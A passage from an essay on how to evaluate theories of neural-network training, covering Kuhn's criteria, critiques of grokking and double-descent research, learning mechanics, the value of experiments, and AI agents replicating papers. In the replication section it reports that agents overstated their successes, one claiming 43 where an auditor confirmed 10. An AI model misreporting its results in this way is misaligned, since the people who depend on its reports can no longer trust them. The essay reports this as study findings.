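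A reader can check a theory for contradictions with pen and paper. Ahmed and colleagues offered a bound as proof that flat minima generalise better, but the published formula contradicts this claim because it falls as sharpness rises. Agreement with other theories and the number of assumptions are also easy to check, but judging accuracy and fruitfulness requires experimental results. Kuhn recognised that these criteria can conflict and offered no formula for weighing them. In this field, for example, the flat minima theory is simple and applies to almost any network but makes poor predictions about width, while the central flow is accurate but applies only to full-batch training.

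Biderman and colleagues think it makes little sense to judge most current AI research by these criteria, because most of that research does not try to produce theories that predict results across many settings. They suggest looking at whether researchers can do three things, each harder than the one before: predict a property of a model before training ends, correct a run that is heading for a bad result, and design a procedure that reliably produces the property they want. By this standard, they see good progress in research on how models memorise text and very little in research on fairness.

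One example of a good prediction comes from Charles Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue of that length must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. This was a severe test, since without Darwin's reasoning nobody had reason to expect such an odd insect. But a few years of failed searches would have been only weak evidence against him, because a rare moth is easy to miss. Tests of training theories can also provide strong evidence when they succeed but weak evidence when they fail. For example, failing to find an effect in small networks is weak evidence against a theory that predicts it only in large ones.

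### Puzzles that may not be worth solving

An explanation may be true and still not be worth testing. Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue this in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, using the well-known puzzles of lottery tickets, double descent and grokking as examples.

According to the textbook rule, making a network larger improves its performance on new data up to a point, after which it starts to memorise its training examples and gets worse. In double descent, performance gets worse as expected, but then improves again as the network grows further. In grokking, a network gets every training example right early in training but does badly on new ones until much later, when it suddenly does well on those too.

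Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that double descent or grokking matters much to people who build models. Double descent usually disappears with suitable regularisation, and the scaling studies by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams generally did not show it. Grokking appears mainly on small artificial data sets, such as arithmetic problems, and weakens as the data set grows. Researchers have produced it on other data by making the starting weights unusually large. Part of its apparent suddenness comes from plotting accuracy, because a plot of the loss is often much smoother. Yet the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and lottery tickets had been cited 7,272 times in total by June 2025.

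Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying puzzles such as double descent and grokking, which take few resources to study and can expose errors in broader theories. Double descent led researchers to re-examine the textbook rule about model size, and work on grokking led one team to find and fix a numerical instability in softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. They object to explanations made to fit a single puzzle. Karl Popper had criticised scientists for adding assumptions that only restored agreement with the facts, much like the first repairs to the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that the full list of calculations that produced a network is already a perfect explanation of it, since it predicts everything about that network, but it offers no general lesson for building the next one.

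Besides preregistration, they recommend publishing negative results, sharing code that reproduces each phenomenon, and comparing rival explanations directly. They also argue that estimates of which research will be useful are noisy but better than chance, in response to the objection that nobody can know this in advance. This claim is plausible for large differences between projects, but they do not test it, and experts have done badly at a related forecasting task.

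### A mechanics of learning and its critics

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about theory. They argue that researchers are already building a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts average quantities during training, such as the loss or the sharpness, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

Some of the evidence comes from idealised networks that mathematicians can solve. In one, every layer is infinitely wide. The starting weights must shrink as the width grows, or the activations would explode, and how fast the last layer's weights shrink determines how the network trains. If they shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, the hidden activations hardly change during training, and researchers can calculate the final network exactly. If they shrink in proportion to one over the width, the hidden activations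 do change, so the network can learn new features. This work contributed to maximal update parameterisation, a practical method for tuning settings on a small network and transferring them to a large one.

Some rules relate one training setting to another. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of SGD almost unchanged. Anyone with a small network can check a rule like this, so it is much easier to refute than an explanation of why networks generalise.

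Simon and colleagues also state a broader belief in a refutable form. Many theorists assume that real networks approximate infinite ones, so that finite size saves money but generally worsens performance. A general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way would refute this assumption. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can yet predict the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. A theory that did so would be impressive, because a wrong theory would be unlikely to give the right exponents for several different data sets.

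*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, accepts that there will probably be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer objects that the field has mostly explained facts that were already known. The main exception is the transfer of settings, but in the reviewer's view toy models or plain experiments could have led to it too. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with language models. The reviewer also notes that learning mechanics does not try to uncover the algorithm inside a particular network, so it could not be used to audit one.

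Simon and colleagues anticipated some of this. According to the review, they reply, among other things, that few people have worked on the theory so far and that a partial theory can be useful before anyone can explain a whole language model. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and they expect learning mechanics to help with that study.

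The complaint about known facts is too strong for some of this work. A known fact can support a theory that could not have been adjusted to fit it, and the central flow's match with real training runs is support of this kind. The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer, because Simon and colleagues themselves list usefulness among seven requirements for the theory, and most of the benefits they describe are still in the future.

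A commenter on the review offered a different defence, arguing that the theory of the learning process is now fairly good but still explains little about the best language models, so the important complexity probably lies in the data. Nobody could draw that conclusion from a worse theory. The reviewer replied that researchers already had a reason to look at the data in 2016, when experiments showed that networks can fit random labels, even though they cannot generalise from them. The same network and training method can therefore succeed or fail depending on the task. The reviewer added that data cannot be the full explanation, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of it, and doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful.

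### Choosing which experiment to buy

A research group that can afford only one experiment has to weigh what each candidate might change against its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer is about to spend $10 million on a training run and gives a new explanation a 0.3 probability of being true. Switching to a different training schedule would save $1 million if the explanation is true and waste $500,000 if it is false. Switching without a test would therefore lose $50,000 on average, so the developer should keep the old schedule unless that probability rises above one third.

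The value of an experiment is the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average benefit of changing it. The large test below has a 34% chance of a positive result. Switching after a positive result would gain $691,000 on average, so the test is worth about $235,000.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if true, if false | Belief after a positive result | Worth | Cost | Net gain |
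|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result that rivals also predict | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.325 | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Small test | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.50 | $105,000 | $2,000 | $103,000 |
| Large test | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.79 | $235,000 | $150,000 | $85,000 |
| Small test, then large test if positive | | 0.90 after both | $178,500 | $65,000 on average | $113,500 |

The first experiment has no value to this developer on its own, because even a positive result would leave belief in the explanation just below one third, and the developer would keep the old schedule either way. The best plan is to run the small test first and the large one only if the small one succeeds. This assumes that the two results are independent of each other, given whether the explanation is true. If the same flaw in the method could distort both results, the second test adds less evidence.

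The best choice of test depends on the stakes as well as the test's price. If the run cost $20 million and the possible gain and loss both doubled, the developer should go straight to the large test, for a net gain of $320,000. In the original example, no test could be worth more than $300,000, because even a perfect test would save $1 million only 30% of the time.

University researchers rarely make million-dollar decisions based on an explanation. They may be deciding which project to pursue next, and nobody can put an exact dollar value on that choice. They can still write down in advance what they would do after each possible result of an experiment. If they would do the same thing in every case, the experiment will not help them decide.

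### Forecasting the result instead

A good forecast could sometimes replace a small test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tried to predict which of each pair had won on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that finds and summarises earlier research. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

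They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, and five of them judged each of 45 pairs from their own specialities. The majority vote picked the winner in 22 pairs, slightly worse than a coin flip, while the system picked the winner in 29. With only 45 pairs, the size of the system's lead is uncertain. On 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

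Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with the research summaries, and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing. But they ran each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score only about 25%, so these models may have had some skill that their inconsistent answers hid. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

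If the 77% accuracy held up, the forecast would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for a pair with even odds, higher than the 2.3 of the small test in the invented example. But Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "rethinking" or "understanding", which would remove most tests of theories of training. Their results show that a model can learn to guess which method will win, but not whether it could guess which explanation is right.

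### What AI agents can replicate

AI agents can now write code, run it and fix errors with little help, which makes replication cheaper. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers chose one central result from each paper in advance, and also set how closely an agent had to match it and how much computing the agent could use. Each agent tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded.

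| What the original researchers released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The agent's most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 attempts it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong model or file. In another 76, it ran the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. No human tried to reproduce the same results, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random variation or a flaw in the paper.

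Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing was seldom the problem. The agents' own reports were unreliable. One agent claimed 43 successes when a separate AI auditor confirmed 10, while the best agent claimed 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the rates do not show what the strongest agents can do.

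*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained for this work. The agent, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and directs a larger coding agent, Codex, based on GPT-5.5. For each of the 310 tasks, drawn from 100 papers, Faraday had one hour and a seventh of a chip to recreate a figure it could not see, on a smaller scale if necessary. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on.

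These percentages measure wins over other agents, as scored by an AI judge, not successful replications. Human experts also preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases where the judge saw a large advantage for it. Falck and colleagues did not test whether people prefer Faraday's work on average.

One paper claimed that an agent playing a computer game learned skills that it could use on new tasks. In Claude's best attempt to test this, the program started with a library of ready-made skills, including some that solved the new tasks. This was not a severe test, because the program could produce the expected figure whether or not the claim was true. Faraday had the program learn the skills first.

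Larger audits have found that many papers are hard to reproduce. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to compare the claims in 100 papers with the papers' code (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Of these papers, 87 had released code, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the claimed refutations turned out to be wrong.

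Complete replication is also still expensive. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a group called SAI reviewed all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. It completed 105 reproductions, and only 8 confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims. Fully reproducing a paper cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, each confirmed reproduction cost $66, but it covered only one result, chosen as the cheapest that supported the paper's main claim.

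AI agents mainly reduce the cost of skilled labour, such as installing old software, rewriting missing code and running the same small experiment with 50 seeds. They don't make computing cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each experiment to 96 hours on an H100 chip, while training Grok 4 took over two million times as much chip time by Epoch AI's estimate. People still have to check the agents' work, although the audit by Iversen and colleagues suggests this can be quick. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the audit's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect.

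Replication by itself also does little to separate rival explanations. An agent that repeated the original batch normalisation experiments perfectly would confirm that the method speeds up training, which all the rival explanations predict. To test the covariate shift explanation, Santurkar and colleagues had to think of adding noise after the normalisation layers. Once someone has had such an idea, an agent may be able to carry it out. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday 20 variations on published experiments, with a new data set or a new claim, and the AI judge preferred Faraday's work to Codex's in 19. Another AI model had proposed the variations, and nobody has checked the judge's scores on them against human opinion.
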